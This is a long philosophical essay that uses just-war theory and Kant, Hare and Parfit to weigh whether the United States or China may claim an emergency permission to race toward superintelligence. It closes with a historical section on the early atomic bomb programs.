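Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong" in *On What Matters* (2011), two of which matter here. An act is permissible relative to the facts if it would be permissible given everything relevant, known or unknown. It is permissible relative to the evidence if it would be permissible if things were as the agent's evidence indicates. In an example from McMahan's *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994), the law enforcement agent Eliot Ness attacks the identical twin of the gangster Al Capone, reasonably believing that the twin is Capone. Ness is in fact attacking an innocent man, but relative to his evidence he may be doing exactly what he should.

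Suppose American satellites photograph a huge new data centre in western China, and American intelligence intercepts a message about leaving the Americans helpless. Chinese analysts meanwhile see an American lead, tighter chip controls and talk in Washington of a new Manhattan Project. Neither government plans to subjugate the other, but each has good evidence that the other might. Neither therefore faces the emergency it claims, but both may have a case given their evidence. Their cases do not contradict each other because the two governments have different information.

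McMahan considers an attacker like Ness excused rather than justified, and Vitoria would have agreed. The distinction matters most before the act. A leader deciding whether to bomb a data centre can rely on what her evidence supports, since she has nothing else to go on, but not on the expectation that people will excuse her if she turns out to be wrong.

But the evidence a government has depends on how hard it looks. A government that turns down mutual inspections, or promotes the analysts who write the most alarming reports, will accumulate evidence of an emergency whether or not there is one. Vitoria had this in mind when he wrote that a prince's error may be deliberate. Other people also keep their rights whatever a foreign intelligence file contains. Capone's brother can surely run, and most people would let him fight back. A government can therefore have evidence-relative permission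 to attempt something without others being obliged to tolerate it.

### Both in the wrong

The philosopher Brian Orend thinks that leaders in a supreme emergency cannot act rightly. In passages that Parkin quotes, he calls such an emergency a moral tragedy, in which every workable option involves a serious moral violation. In his view, killing innocent people is wrong even if it saves many others, but so is letting an enemy massacre or enslave one's own people. Parkin, who defends a similar view, adds that one option can be clearly preferable to the others and still be wrong.

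An American and a Chinese leader could face this tragedy at the same time, and both would do wrong whatever they chose. Parkin would consider excusing them, because neither had a justified option. Uwe Steinhoff objects that a leader always has a choice, since she can let the disaster happen. Parkin grants that she can, but replies that this would also be unjustifiable. Walzer agrees that leaders who override rights are guilty, but believes they ought to do so anyway in a true emergency.

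Orend's view respects the victims more than the others do, but it gives a leader little help. If racing and restraint are both wrong and both excusable, she still has to pick one. A tragedy also requires that no decent option exist. Parkin has in mind a threat like large-scale massacre and enslavement. If restraint would only leave her country weaker, or if the rival would accept a pause, the leader has a decent option and can't appeal to tragedy. If she wrongly believed that her people faced enslavement, she would have made a mistake about the facts, and the question would again be whether her evidence excused her.

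### Two people in a dark hut

A smaller case helps separate these views. Ana and Ben are sheltering from a storm in a mountain hut. A ranger has told each of them by radio that an armed killer is on the way. In the dark, each sees the other reach for a gun. Neither is the killer, neither has time to speak, and each will die unless he or she shoots first.

Under Vitoria's rule neither side is just, because Ana and Ben have not wronged each other, but both are excused because they made an honest mistake. Hobbes would let both of them shoot. Both are justified relative to their evidence, though relative to the facts neither had any reason to reach for a gun. The tragedy view fits least well, because Ana would do nothing wrong by holding her fire and dying. A president who held fire would be letting other people die, so the view is more plausible for governments than for individuals.

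McMahan considers a closely related case, in which a wholly innocent attacker will kill someone unless the victim kills him first. McMahan believes both may defend themselves. He gives the example of a pilot who has good reason to bomb a military facility and knows, to his regret, that the bombs will also kill a few innocent civilians nearby. McMahan thinks the pilot is justified, the civilians may try to kill him in self-defense, and he may defend himself against them. McMahan concludes that two parties can each be justified in trying to kill the other, which he admits is controversial.

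He has more trouble explaining why it should be true. The best reason for permitting self-defense is usually that the attacker is to blame, since if someone has to suffer, it is fairer that the guilty person should. That principle doesn't apply when nobody is guilty. Another explanation is that people are allowed to give some priority to their own lives. This would cover both Ana and Ben, and two governments that each put their own citizens first. But on its own, it would also let Ana kill an uninvolved hiker if that would save her. Almost everyone thinks that killing an innocent bystander as a means of survival is wrong, and McMahan can find no fully convincing difference between that and killing an innocent attacker.

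Michael Otsuka used that lack of difference to argue against killing in such cases. McMahan (2018) restates his argument in *Nonresponsible Killers*. It is normally wrong to kill an innocent bystander to save one life. A person who is in no way responsible for the threat he poses is morally no different from a bystander, so it is normally wrong to kill him too, even in self-defense. McMahan's example is a child soldier of about twelve, abducted, indoctrinated and drugged, who is about to kill a soldier fighting in a just war. McMahan defends Otsuka's argument but has given up his own broader 1994 claim, which also protected attackers who are responsible for what they do but not to blame for it. Ana and Ben are attackers of that kind, because they choose to shoot and have reasons for it. Governments are even more clearly responsible, since they decide on AI programs over months and with advisers.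 Otsuka's argument therefore applies far better to children in Shanghai or Chicago than to the two cabinets.

Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, distinguishes two ways to justify harming someone. The first is that the person is liable to the harm. A villain who attacks an innocent person loses his right against defensive harm because he is responsible for an unjust attack and the defender is not. Rodin lists fourteen factors that affect this comparison, including the size and probability of the threatened harm and the intention behind it. The second is that the harm is the lesser evil, counting the effects on everyone. Ana and Ben match on all the relevant factors, so neither is liable, and Ben's death is not a lesser evil than Ana's. Rodin's account therefore appears to give neither of them a justification, though both have an excellent excuse.

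Different intentions could put the two governments in different moral positions. McMahan describes an overcrowded lifeboat that will sink unless someone leaves it. Every passenger's weight threatens the others, but he thinks it more plausible to regard them all as innocent people in a bad situation than as people who violate one another's rights. He then imagines a misanthrope with a life jacket who climbed aboard hoping to sink the boat. This passenger plainly does threaten the others' rights. A government that wanted a decisive advantage to rule its rival would resemble the misanthrope, even if it also had reason to be afraid.

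If both governments are innocent in the way Ana and Ben are, each is permitted to do less harm to the other than if the other were to blame. McMahan says that a person facing an innocent attacker has a duty to retreat whenever retreating is at least as safe as killing him. She might also have to disable him instead of killing him, even if this leaves her with a small additional risk. Neither duty applies when the attacker is to blame. If American officials became convinced that Beijing was sincerely afraid, they would have to accept somewhat more risk to avoid harming China than if they believed it was bent on conquest. Beijing would have to do the same for the United States, and governments usually have time to talk to each other before they act.

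### When other people carry the risk

Suppose the walls of the hut are thin and strangers are sleeping in tents outside. If Ana fires, the bullet may go through Ben and the wall and kill one of them. Even if she may prefer her own life to Ben's, it doesn't follow that she may endanger the campers. They have done nothing to make themselves liable to harm, so on Rodin's account only a lesser-evil justification could permit her to put them at risk. Even then they would keep their rights, and she would owe them some apology or compensation. In Rodin's example, a man rushing to save an infant at the edge of a cliff bruises a bystander's ribs, and the bystander still has a complaint even though the rescue is justified.

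McMahan describes a case with much greater harm. People fleeing a murderer must cross a narrow, wobbly bridge on which an innocent hiker is standing. If they run across, they will almost certainly shake her off to her death. He thinks it would be wrong to run across to save one person, but he allows that it could be permissible to do so to save five.

Almost four in five people live in neither the United States nor China, and a loss of control would endanger them too. In the bridge case, five people escape and one dies, whereas a government in an AI race may expose several billion people to some chance of death to protect far fewer from conquest. On this comparison, racing could be justified only if the chance of catastrophe were very low or if the rival's victory would also be terrible for everyone else.

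Both governments can have permission to favor their own people, but lesser-evil reasoning makes it harder for both to be right. It counts the effects on everyone, so it should give the same answer whichever government uses it. An American victory and a Chinese victory cannot each be better for the world than the other. One may be better, or both may be worse than having no race. Each government could still reasonably believe, on different evidence, that its own victory was the better outcome. But given the facts, at most one could be right in telling an Indonesian that its victory was worth the risk to her. Both could justify that risk only if they gave up the goal of winning and argued that two evenly matched programs would keep everyone safer than one.

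Lazar reports a related argument against Walzer's view that soldiers on both sides are moral equals. An army may cause unintended civilian deaths only in proportion to the value of its objective. When Islamic State set out to capture Mosul, success would itself have been an evil, so no number of civilian deaths could be proportionate. Similarly, the risk of a hurried training run can be proportionate only if the resulting lead benefits others besides the government that gains it.

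Even if a small chance of harm can justify defensive action, that does not necessarily help a racing government. Rodin thinks it would be permissible to kill a man to stop him from playing Russian roulette with another person, even if only one of the gun's ten chambers was loaded. An advocate of racing could cite this to show that a ten percent chance of Chinese domination would be enough to act on. But a country that trains a system it may be unable to control also risks other people's lives, and Indonesia could cite the same example against both racers.

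Outsiders might also want to take sides. In the case of the pilot and the civilians, McMahan thinks third parties may help neither. For innocent attackers generally, he is more willing to let people intervene if they have a special tie to one of the parties, such as a parent defending a child. An American ally that refused to sell chipmaking equipment to China might defend its policy on that basis. But it would be acting out of loyalty, and could not claim to be enforcing justice on everyone's behalf.

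### Whether a free country has the better claim

Advocates of an American race can answer that the two countries differ in ways that Ana and Ben do not. Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with superintelligence would have a kind of power no one has had before. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Robots would not refuse, AI surveillance could find every dissenter, and the regime might last indefinitely. He says he values democracy partly because he does not know which values are right and wants people to remain free to argue and change course.

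This is the right kind of argument to make to the people who bear the risk, because it is about what would be better for everyone. It relies on a forecast that Beijing would use a decisive advantage to impose its system on others and that Washington would not.

Writing in his newsletter Nonzero in February 2026, Robert Wright questions the American half of this. He grants for the sake of argument that China's political system makes a Chinese victory especially worrying. But China, he writes, has not launched a military assault on a sovereign nation since it invaded Vietnam in 1979 and withdrew a month later. His list of American violations of the United Nations Charter since then includes the invasions of Grenada, Panama and Iraq, the bombing of Serbia, and President Trump's attacks on Iran in June 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026. He doubts that an extraterrestrial observer would think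 China was obviously the one to fear.

This record is weaker evidence of China's future conduct than it looks. For most of those years China had little ability to fight far from its borders, and it has never renounced taking Taiwan by force. How a country behaves while others can stop it is a poor guide to what it would do when nobody could. The best American evidence is probably the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States alone had atomic bombs and did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. Still, Wright is correct that freedom at home and restraint abroad are separate matters, because elections protect Americans from their government much better than they protect foreigners, who have no vote.

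Judging by Walzer's example of Nazism, an enemy must be far worse than autocratic to justify his exception. He thought a Nazi victory threatened everything decent in human life because of what the Nazis did to the peoples they ruled. The absence of free elections in Germany would not have been enough. An American who wanted to use Walzer's exception against China would need evidence of what Beijing would do to a defeated United States. The most serious evidence is the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which the United Nations human rights office said in 2022 may amount to crimes against humanity. It shows how the Party can treat a minority it regards as a threat, but not that the Party plans to massacre or enslave foreign nations. The case for preferring an American victory may be strong and still not meet Walzer's standard.

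A Chinese advocate would describe the contest as resistance to domination. Xi's complaints about containment already suggest this, and the Party teaches that foreign powers humiliated China for a century after the Opium War began in 1839. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not living at someone else's mercy, so a slave with a gentle master is still unfree. By that definition, a United States with a decisive advantage would leave China unfree even if it meant to rule kindly.

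Americans can reply that the Chinese already live at the mercy of a Party they cannot vote out. That is a fair point against the Party, but the Chinese could still lose a great deal under a second master over whom they had even less influence. Walzer's exception protects them, not the Party's hold on power. A regime's character is relevant to which victory would be worse, but much less relevant to whether its people have a right to survive, because nobody forfeits the right to life by living under a bad government.

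Democracy can even count against a country's citizens. Lazar explains that some of Walzer's critics think civilians can become permissible targets if they contribute to an unjust war through taxes, war work or, in democracies, votes. By that reasoning, American voters would bear more responsibility for a reckless American AI program than Chinese citizens would for a Chinese one. Lazar thinks the consequences of accepting this view of civilians are too serious, and he is surely right that voters should not become targets. But an advocate of racing cannot use a country's free elections as a reason to hold it less responsible for the dangers it creates.

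### Who may judge

Vitoria's reasoning shows the danger of judging the question by the enemy's character. He denies that a difference of religion is a just cause of war. Yet he argues that sincere belief is not enough to make a war just, partly because, if it were, even Turks and Saracens might wage just wars against Christians. He treats this as absurd and does not ask whether it might sometimes be true. An American who rejects symmetry between the two sides because it would put Beijing on a level with Washington reasons the same way.

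Francisco de Vitoria thought that princes had extra duties because they have no superior and so judge their own cause. A ruler who doubts his title must examine it and listen calmly to the other side. Vitoria also held that the decision to go to war should not rest with the king alone or with a few advisers, because a king can easily be mistaken and his mistake would ruin multitudes. An AI emergency that a president declared on secret evidence, after hearing from a handful of officials and company executives, would not meet this standard. Other governments would be less partial judges, since they share the danger and have less to gain from either side's victory, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to accept their verdict.

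Vitoria also considers a disputed city that has no lawful possessor and whose heir nobody can identify. If one claimant offers to divide it or to compromise, he says, the other must accept, even if he is strong enough to seize the whole city. Grotius gives similar advice in *On Doubtful Causes*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on war and peace. He says that when the justice of a cause is doubtful, rulers should avoid war and try negotiation or arbitration, and that if neither side possesses what they both claim, they should divide it.

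Nobody yet possesses superintelligence, so by Vitoria's rule, a government that was unsure whether its rival meant to dominate it would have to accept a fair offer to share control of the technology, even if it was ahead. An American official could object that two countries can divide a province but not a decisive advantage, and that China might cheat. The rule would probably not bind a government that could not detect cheating. If it could, its lead would not entitle it to refuse the offer.

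## What happens if every state may use the permission

A critic who asks "What if everyone did that?" of a government that claims an emergency may be raising any of four objections. The first is that the government contradicts itself if it claims a permission and denies it to a rival in the same position. The second is that nobody could will the permission as a law for all states, or even admit to acting on it. The third is that the world would become more dangerous if states accepted such a rule. The fourth is that if all governments use the permission to protect their nations, they will protect them less well than if none had used it.

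These objections rest on different premises, so answering one may not answer the others. For example, a government can be consistent and still join a race that ruins it.

### Accepting the claim in reverse

The consistency objection appeals to universalizability, the requirement that anyone who claims a permission must grant it to everyone in a relevantly similar position. The philosopher R. M. Hare gave a well-known account of it, based on two premises, in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). The first is that someone who makes a moral judgment about one case commits himself to the same judgment about every relevantly similar case, whoever is involved. The second is that if he makes the judgment sincerely, he must be willing to have people act on it even in a case where he would suffer.

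In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison. B wants to imprison A. If B says he ought to, he has to accept that C ought to imprison him, which he probably can't do. Hare thought the argument would work even if C did not exist, because B can still imagine himself in A's place.

If a president says that the United States may sabotage Chinese data centres because China's AI program threatens American survival, he has to accept that China may sabotage data centres in Virginia if the American program threatens China's survival. He may still try to stop the attack, since a liberty of the kind Hobbes described leaves others free to resist. But he can't condemn the Chinese attack as wrong in principle while defending an American one on the same grounds.

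The president may accept this. Many officials think that any state would do the same in their place, and some would think less of a Chinese leader who did not. Hare knew that his argument would do little to persuade people who will accept their own principles at any cost. He called them fanatics, and his example was a Nazi who, on discovering that he had Jewish parents, would agree that he should die. Hare thought such people were rare, but officials who believe that great powers may sabotage one another are much more common.

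In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to close this gap. He argued that a person who fully imagines being each person affected by his choice must give their preferences the same weight as his own. A president who did that would have to give the wishes of Chinese and Indonesians the same weight as those of Americans. Few governments would agree to this, because they believe they owe their own citizens more.

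Consistency rules out a permission for one country only, but it does not show that a permission for every country would be good. For example, a rule that let all drivers ignore red lights when they were late would treat everyone alike, but it would kill many people.

Walzer has faced a version of this objection. Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, points out that Walzer condemns all terrorism, which he defines as the random killing of civilians for a political goal, yet accepts British raids that fit this definition. If Britain could use the exception in 1940, a stateless people facing destruction could presumably use it too. Walzer later softened his position. Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, quotes him as allowing that in rare cases people might find excuses for terrorism, though not a justification. This brings his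 views on states and on terrorists closer together, but consistency also requires anyone who wants the exception for their own side to accept that people they fear may use it.

### A law for all states

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant states his basic moral test as a command to act so that you can will your maxim, the principle you act on, as a universal law, whatever your purpose. The objection based on this test has two premises: that it is wrong to act on a maxim you could not rationally will for everyone, and that nobody could rationally will this one for everyone.

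The maxim behind a race might be "when a rival's growing power threatens us, we may set aside ordinary limits". Kant's best-known example of a maxim that fails when everyone adopts it is making a false promise to get money. If everyone in need did that, nobody would believe such promises, and the trick would stop working. The race maxim does not fail as clearly, because every frightened state could cut its safety tests just as quickly if the others did the same. The maxim could still achieve its purpose if each government only wanted to avoid falling behind, but not if each wanted a decisive lead, since only one can have it.

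That result should not carry much weight, because there is nothing wrong with every player trying to win a chess tournament, even though only one can. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) mentions a similar difficulty when he asks whether one could rationally will that everyone practise medicine, or that no one should. Kantians have to refine the test to handle such cases.

Even if a world governed by a maxim is conceivable, Kant also asks whether a person could will it. The race maxim does worse on this test. A government that values its security would have to will that every other state set aside ordinary limits whenever that state felt threatened. Because the United States is the leading AI power, its growth would most often trigger the permission. It would be authorizing any country with reason to fear its laboratories to sabotage them. A weaker state might find the maxim more attractive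 until it began to catch up.

### Saying it aloud

In an appendix to the same essay, Kant adds a test for politics. An action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its maxim has to be kept secret. He reasons that if I have to hide my plan because announcing it would turn everyone against me, the plan must threaten everyone.

One of Kant's cases is very close to the race argument. He argues that weaker states may not jointly attack a formidable neighbor that has not yet injured them, on the assumption that it will oppress them because it can. If they announced such a policy, the stronger state would strike first or divide them, bringing on the harm they feared sooner. He later mocks politicians who treat the mere probability of another state's superiority as a legal ground for destroying it.

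Another of Kant's cases concerns a state whose salvation depends on getting out of a promise to another state. Kant thinks a government that openly claimed the right to do this would soon have no allies, so the claim is illegitimate. An agreement to limit the training of AI systems would be worth little if either party had announced that it would drop the limits whenever it judged its survival to be at stake.

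Practice since Kant's time suggests that he overstated this. Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it openly lets members withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized their supreme interests. An emergency exception can therefore survive being made public if states that use it must give notice and reasons. But the clause has also done harm. North Korea invoked it in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

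In AI, the publicity test works best against covert measures. A secret plan to cripple a rival's data centres would fail the test because the rival, on learning of it, would move or harden them and might retaliate early. The American race for dominance, however, is public policy that the president openly advertises. Kant warned that being able to avow a maxim does not make it just, since a state with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal its plans.

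Kant also proposed a positive version: any maxim that needs publicity to succeed agrees with both right and politics. This looks too generous. A threat to sabotage a rival's data centres if it comes close to superintelligence works only if the rival knows about it, and the same is true of a threat to destroy a city. Kant thought that a maxim that needs publicity must serve ends the public shares, but people may also comply out of fear.

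Kant's view of preventive war is less settled than the appendix suggests. In *The Science of Right* (1797), he writes that another state's active preparation of armaments gives a state a right of prevention, and he counts even a formidable increase in the other state's power through new territory as a threat. The two texts may be compatible, because the later one describes states without common laws, while the appendix deals with states that have already made some compact to keep the peace.

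In *Kant on Just War and 'Unjust Enemies'*, Shell (2005) argues that Kant was less averse to force, including pre-emptive war, than people often suppose. She quotes his claim that nobody has to respect another's possessions without a "symmetrical assurance" of the same restraint in return. Nor does a person have to wait for an attack, because he can see in himself how much people like to dominate others. Kant adds that people who fight in a condition without such assurance do each other no injustice, since what is valid for one is valid for the other, but that they do injustice "to the highest degree" by wishing to stay in that condition.

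He is writing there about individuals, though he thinks of states without a common law similarly. If the reasoning carries over, the United States and China would not wrong each other by racing while neither had any assurance about the other, but they would do wrong by refusing to seek that assurance. This is very different from the simple verdict that the race maxim fails because not everyone could act on it. The permission would also be temporary, because a government would lose it by turning down a reliable mutual guarantee.

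### What acceptance of the rule would do

Kant's tests concern what an agent can will or openly declare. Other critics judge a rule by what would happen if states generally accepted it, including the resulting mistakes and abuses, and they hold that an emergency exception does worse by this measure than a ban. They can admit that breaking the ban would sometimes do good, but they think no government can be trusted to identify those occasions and that letting governments try will cause more deaths than it prevents.

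Nathanson defends an exceptionless ban on attacking civilians largely on these grounds. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004), shares his concern about what an exception does to a rule. If civilians keep their immunity only until an enemy government becomes frightened enough, that immunity depends on something they can't control. Bellamy's test case is Serbia in the 1990s, when Serbs in Bosnia and Kosovo believed that defeat would bring massacre and expulsion. Bellamy doesn't find their claim of a supreme emergency very plausible, but he thinks Walzer's wording allowed them to make it.

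Bellamy also shows how an exception can create the necessity that it requires. For two decades before 1940, Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the Royal Air Force, and like-minded officers advocated bombing industrial and population centres. Another officer, John Slessor, argued for attacking an army's supply lines, communications and headquarters instead. If Slessor's view had prevailed, he writes, British ministers would have had options in 1940 other than bombing cities or doing nothing. A government that pays for faster AI development but neglects ways of monitoring a rival's program could end up in the same position. It would truthfully say that racing was its only option, because it had prepared no others.

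Orend gives the usual reply, that it is irresponsible to ask leaders to keep every rule while their people face massacre or enslavement. Bellamy answers that leaders can fight much harder without aiming at civilians. In a supreme emergency, he would let them accept almost any number of unintended civilian deaths in attacks on sufficiently important military targets. He thinks fewer people would likely die under his approach, but concedes that he can't prove it.

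Bellamy's ban covers only deliberate killing, so critics of an AI race could not use it against a government that shortens safety tests. They could only question whether the risk was proportionate. His argument is more useful against the claim that racing is the only choice.

The legal philosopher David Luban applied rule-consequentialist reasoning to preventive war in a 2004 essay (central sections later published in Russian as Luban 2016). A preventive war is one that a state starts against a threat that has not yet matured. If international law allowed every state to start such wars, India could attack Pakistan because Pakistan might become more dangerous. But this permission would also make India more dangerous to Pakistan, giving Pakistan a stronger reason to attack first. The same would be true of North and South Korea. Luban fears that wars would become frequent and routine.

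He leaves room for a limited doctrine against what he calls rogue states, meaning militaristic states with a violent ideology, a record of acting on it, and a growing capacity to do harm. He excludes wars fought to protect an economic interest in a rising standard of living, and much of what American and Chinese officials say they might lose to AI competition would fall under that exclusion. He also excludes threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate actions. That would probably rule out bombing a laboratory for fear of an accident, although a defender of the strike could say that training a dangerous system is deliberate even if losing control of it is not.

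Luban's argument is a strong objection to a general license to sabotage, because such a license would have the same structure as a license for preventive war. A license to work faster at home gives the rival a reason to work faster too, but it doesn't directly authorize either country to attack the other.

All these arguments depend on predictions about behavior, and the evidence is mixed. In a 1996 advisory opinion that Benbaji cites, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense in which a state's survival was at stake. This in effect left every nuclear state room to claim an emergency, yet none has used a nuclear weapon in the three decades since. That may only show that nuclear states fear retaliation, but it counts against the idea that states will rush to use any legal exception. They might be more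 tempted by an exception for AI, because cutting a safety test is easy and the rival may never notice.

### When both succeed and both lose

Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in some group successfully follows it, each person will achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had. The simplest cases occur only when the theory gives different people different aims, what each person achieves depends partly on what the others do, and no one's choice affects the others' choices.

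The emergency permission meets the first condition because it lets each government put its own nation's survival first. Benbaji calls Walzer's exception "ego-centric on the state level". People usually take it to mean that a small country facing extermination may save itself even by killing more innocent people than it has citizens.

The numbers in the following table are invented. They give each country's chance of surviving as a free nation, in percent, depending on whether the two governments race or restrain themselves.

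| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States restrains itself** | US 95, China 95 | US 80, China 97 |
| **The United States races** | US 97, China 80 | US 85, China 85 |

Racing raises the American chance of survival from 95 to 97 percent if China restrains itself, and from 80 to 85 percent if China races. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true of China. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and each has an 85 percent chance of survival, although neither has misjudged its own interests. Each would have had a 95 percent chance if both had restrained themselves.

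Racing harms the other country much more than it helps the one that races. A government that races while its rival holds back gains two points, and the rival loses fifteen. A government that joins a race already under way gains five, and the rival loses twelve. Someone who cared equally about both nations would add their chances together and get 190 when both hold back, 177 when one races and 170 when both do, so they would never recommend racing in this example. Parfit argues more generally that a theory which gives everyone the same aims can't be directly self-defeating in this way. The problem arises because each government gives special priority to its own people, which most of us think is proper.

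Parfit illustrates this with two parents who can't communicate. Each can either save his own child from some harm or save the other's child from a greater one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm, even though neither parent is selfish. Governments can end up in the same position without being selfish, since Parfit notes that most of them believe they ought to give priority to their own citizens.

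It is less certain that an AI race has this structure. Parfit doubted that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union did. He thought secret research might fit, because each side would have to choose before knowing the other's choice. But each could see much of what the other produced and deployed, and both faced similar decisions repeatedly, so holding back might lead the other side to hold back later. He also doubted that progress in research alone would let either country dictate to the other.

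AI may fit that last point better than nuclear weapons do, because if an intelligence explosion is possible, progress in research could give one country a decisive advantage. But large data centres are hard to hide, and both governments will make their decisions more than once.

In the example, it matters a great deal whether one government's choice influences the other's. Suppose China will certainly race if the United States does. Racing then gives the United States an 85 percent chance, while restraint gives it 95 percent if China also shows restraint and 80 percent if China races. Restraint is therefore the better choice if the chance that China will follow is more than one in three. The payoffs may also be wrong. If a country that raced alone had only a 94 percent chance, because it might lose control of its own system, the example would be a trust dilemma, in which each government prefers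 restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other.

### Whether self-defeat refutes the permission

Even in a true prisoner's dilemma, Parfit denies that self-interest has failed on its own terms. He distinguishes a universal theory, which applies to everyone, from a collective one, which is meant to succeed when everyone follows it. The theory that each person should do what is best for himself is universal but not collective. It concerns what one person has reason to do, and it is correct about that in the dilemma, since each prisoner does better by confessing. If people were choosing a code for everyone to live by, self-interest would lead them to vote for a different theory.

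An advocate of racing can use this defence if he is only giving advice. He can tell the American government that racing is prudent and that the outcome for the two countries together is not his concern. But a government that claims an emergency is making a moral claim. It is asserting that it is permitted to wrong other people, or at least to expose them to risks it would normally be wrong to impose, so it owes them a justification that goes beyond its own advantage.

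Parfit thinks that morality, unlike self-interest, has to work at the collective level because it is meant to address how we should all act. When ordinary moral priorities are self-defeating, he proposes revising them so that, ideally, we all do what would best achieve everyone's aims. Each parent would save the other's child, and both children would be better off. Governments could likewise keep the aim of protecting their own citizens and pursue it by accepting limits that both sides observe.

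Someone who rejects this view of morality might think that duties to one's own children or citizens are basic. They could say it is sad that everyone is sometimes worse off when everyone fulfills these duties, but that this is no objection to the duties. That position is coherent, but it is hard to combine with an emergency claim. The government's reason for breaking other rules was that its people's survival mattered so much. If a joint policy would make their survival more likely, the same reason favors that policy.

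The objection supports a duty to look for a joint arrangement and to join one if it is reliable, but it doesn't show that one government should hold back alone. If the United States restrains itself while China races, its chance in the example falls to 80 percent, and the collective gain never arrives. Parfit accounts for this in his revised morality by asking each person to do his share only when enough others will do theirs, and with two countries that means both. An American president could reasonably say that he had no such arrangement to join, unless he had refused to discuss one.

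A government can solve many such problems within its own country by taxing people, punishing them, or making the harmful choice impossible. Parfit notes that the problem is greater where there is no government, and that this ought to worry nations as it once worried Hobbes. His example is the spread of nuclear weapons.

### A narrower permission

A defender of emergency reasoning can accept most of these points and still keep an exception. The maxim that fared badly was "when a rival's growing power threatens us, we may set aside ordinary limits". Almost any great power could use it in almost any decade, so a narrower maxim might fare better.

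Hare insisted that a universal principle need not be a general one. "Never lie" is general, but a principle with a long list of conditions can be just as universal, provided that it doesn't mention particular people or countries. An American could exploit this by proposing that only the country with the oldest written national constitution still in force may race, a rule that names no country but permits only his own to race. Role reversal would require him to accept the rule in an imagined case where another country had the older constitution and was racing against his own. He would quickly see that a constitution's age has no bearing on whether a country may race.

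Walzer meant his exception to be rare. In a passage that Benbaji quotes, he describes a "sudden breach" of the rules by leaders after they have held out for a long time. He was thinking of a few desperate months or years. An AI race would be a standing policy, adopted in peacetime and funded over many budgets, so it would resemble the gradual erosion of rules that he wanted leaders to resist.

Other philosophers define the exception more narrowly. Primoratz finds Walzer's version too vague and the ban Nathanson defends unattractive. He proposes a much less permissive exception for "moral disaster", and has in mind the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. The fear that a Chinese victory would end American self-government would not meet that standard. Benbaji focuses on the character of the evil, and thinks leaders may commit a lesser injustice to prevent killing that treats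 its victims as having no moral worth. He also discusses an account on which the exception is a form of self-defense and does not extend to harming bystanders. On that account, the United States would not be allowed to divert an asteroid from New York to Libya.

A narrower maxim for AI, based on these proposals, could allow a state to set aside a limit if three conditions hold. Strong evidence must show that a rival is about to gain the power to destroy or enslave the state's people and intends to use it. The rival must have refused a fair offer of mutual and verifiable restraint. Finally, the measure must not expose other nations to a comparable danger.

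An American could accept this maxim with the roles reversed, because he could hardly deny China the same defense if America planned to enslave it. The government could also announce it publicly, which would give the rival a reason to accept the offer, whereas announcing the broad maxim gives the rival a reason to strike first. If both governments honestly followed this maxim, they would not race in the example above, because each would accept a fair offer from the other and both would keep their 95 percent.

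The objection about the rule's consequences is harder to answer because governments would still judge their own cases. Each could make an offer it knew the other would reject, then cite the rejection as proof of hostile intent. Serb leaders in the 1990s would have said that they met even the strictest conditions. A narrow rule helps by giving outsiders a clearer basis for saying that a government has broken it, but it does not prevent a frightened or dishonest government from misreading its situation.

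A narrow permission also carries a risk, because strong evidence of a rival's intentions might come too late. Advocates of racing will consider this a decisive objection. But a government can offer verifiable restraint, the condition that does most to prevent a mutual race, years before it knows what its rival intends. The rival's response would be part of the evidence.

Some narrow form of the permission can therefore survive all four objections, though Nathanson and Bellamy would still reject it for deliberate attacks on civilians. Using the permission to justify an open-ended race is much harder to defend. Both governments could adopt the narrow form today, but on the public evidence neither could yet invoke it, because neither can show that the other plans to destroy or enslave its people.

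## The Soviet crash atomic program as a mirror

Rival countries also made emergency claims about the atomic bomb. Refugee scientists in Britain and the United States wanted to build the bomb because they feared that Hitler would get it first. Stalin wanted one because the Americans had used theirs, and Mao Zedong wanted one ten years later for similar reasons. The Soviet program is the closest historical parallel to a Chinese version of the American argument about AI. Historians know a good deal about what Soviet leaders feared and what they did to their own people to get the bomb.

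### The German bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. At the end of 1938, German chemists split the uranium atom. In August 1939, Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that an extremely powerful new kind of bomb was conceivable, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from this episode, quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who became a critic of nuclear weapons, on Szilárd's thinking that Germans had made the first discovery and there seemed no reason why they should not stay ahead.

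In Britain two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in 1940 that a bomb would take kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. They wrote that no shelter could protect people on a large scale, and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another one. A British committee known as MAUD agreed in July 1941 that the weapon could be built within about two or three years. According to the Stanford historian David Holloway in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Churchill then decided to build the bomb, and in October 1941 Roosevelt told his adviser Vannevar Bush to explore it.

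The Nazi leadership, by contrast, had decided against a crash program by June 1942. That year Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, what resources he would need. Heisenberg named so small a sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. Speer and the physicists also expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the labor and raw materials for other weapons. Holloway has seen an estimate that only about 1,000 people worked on the German project.

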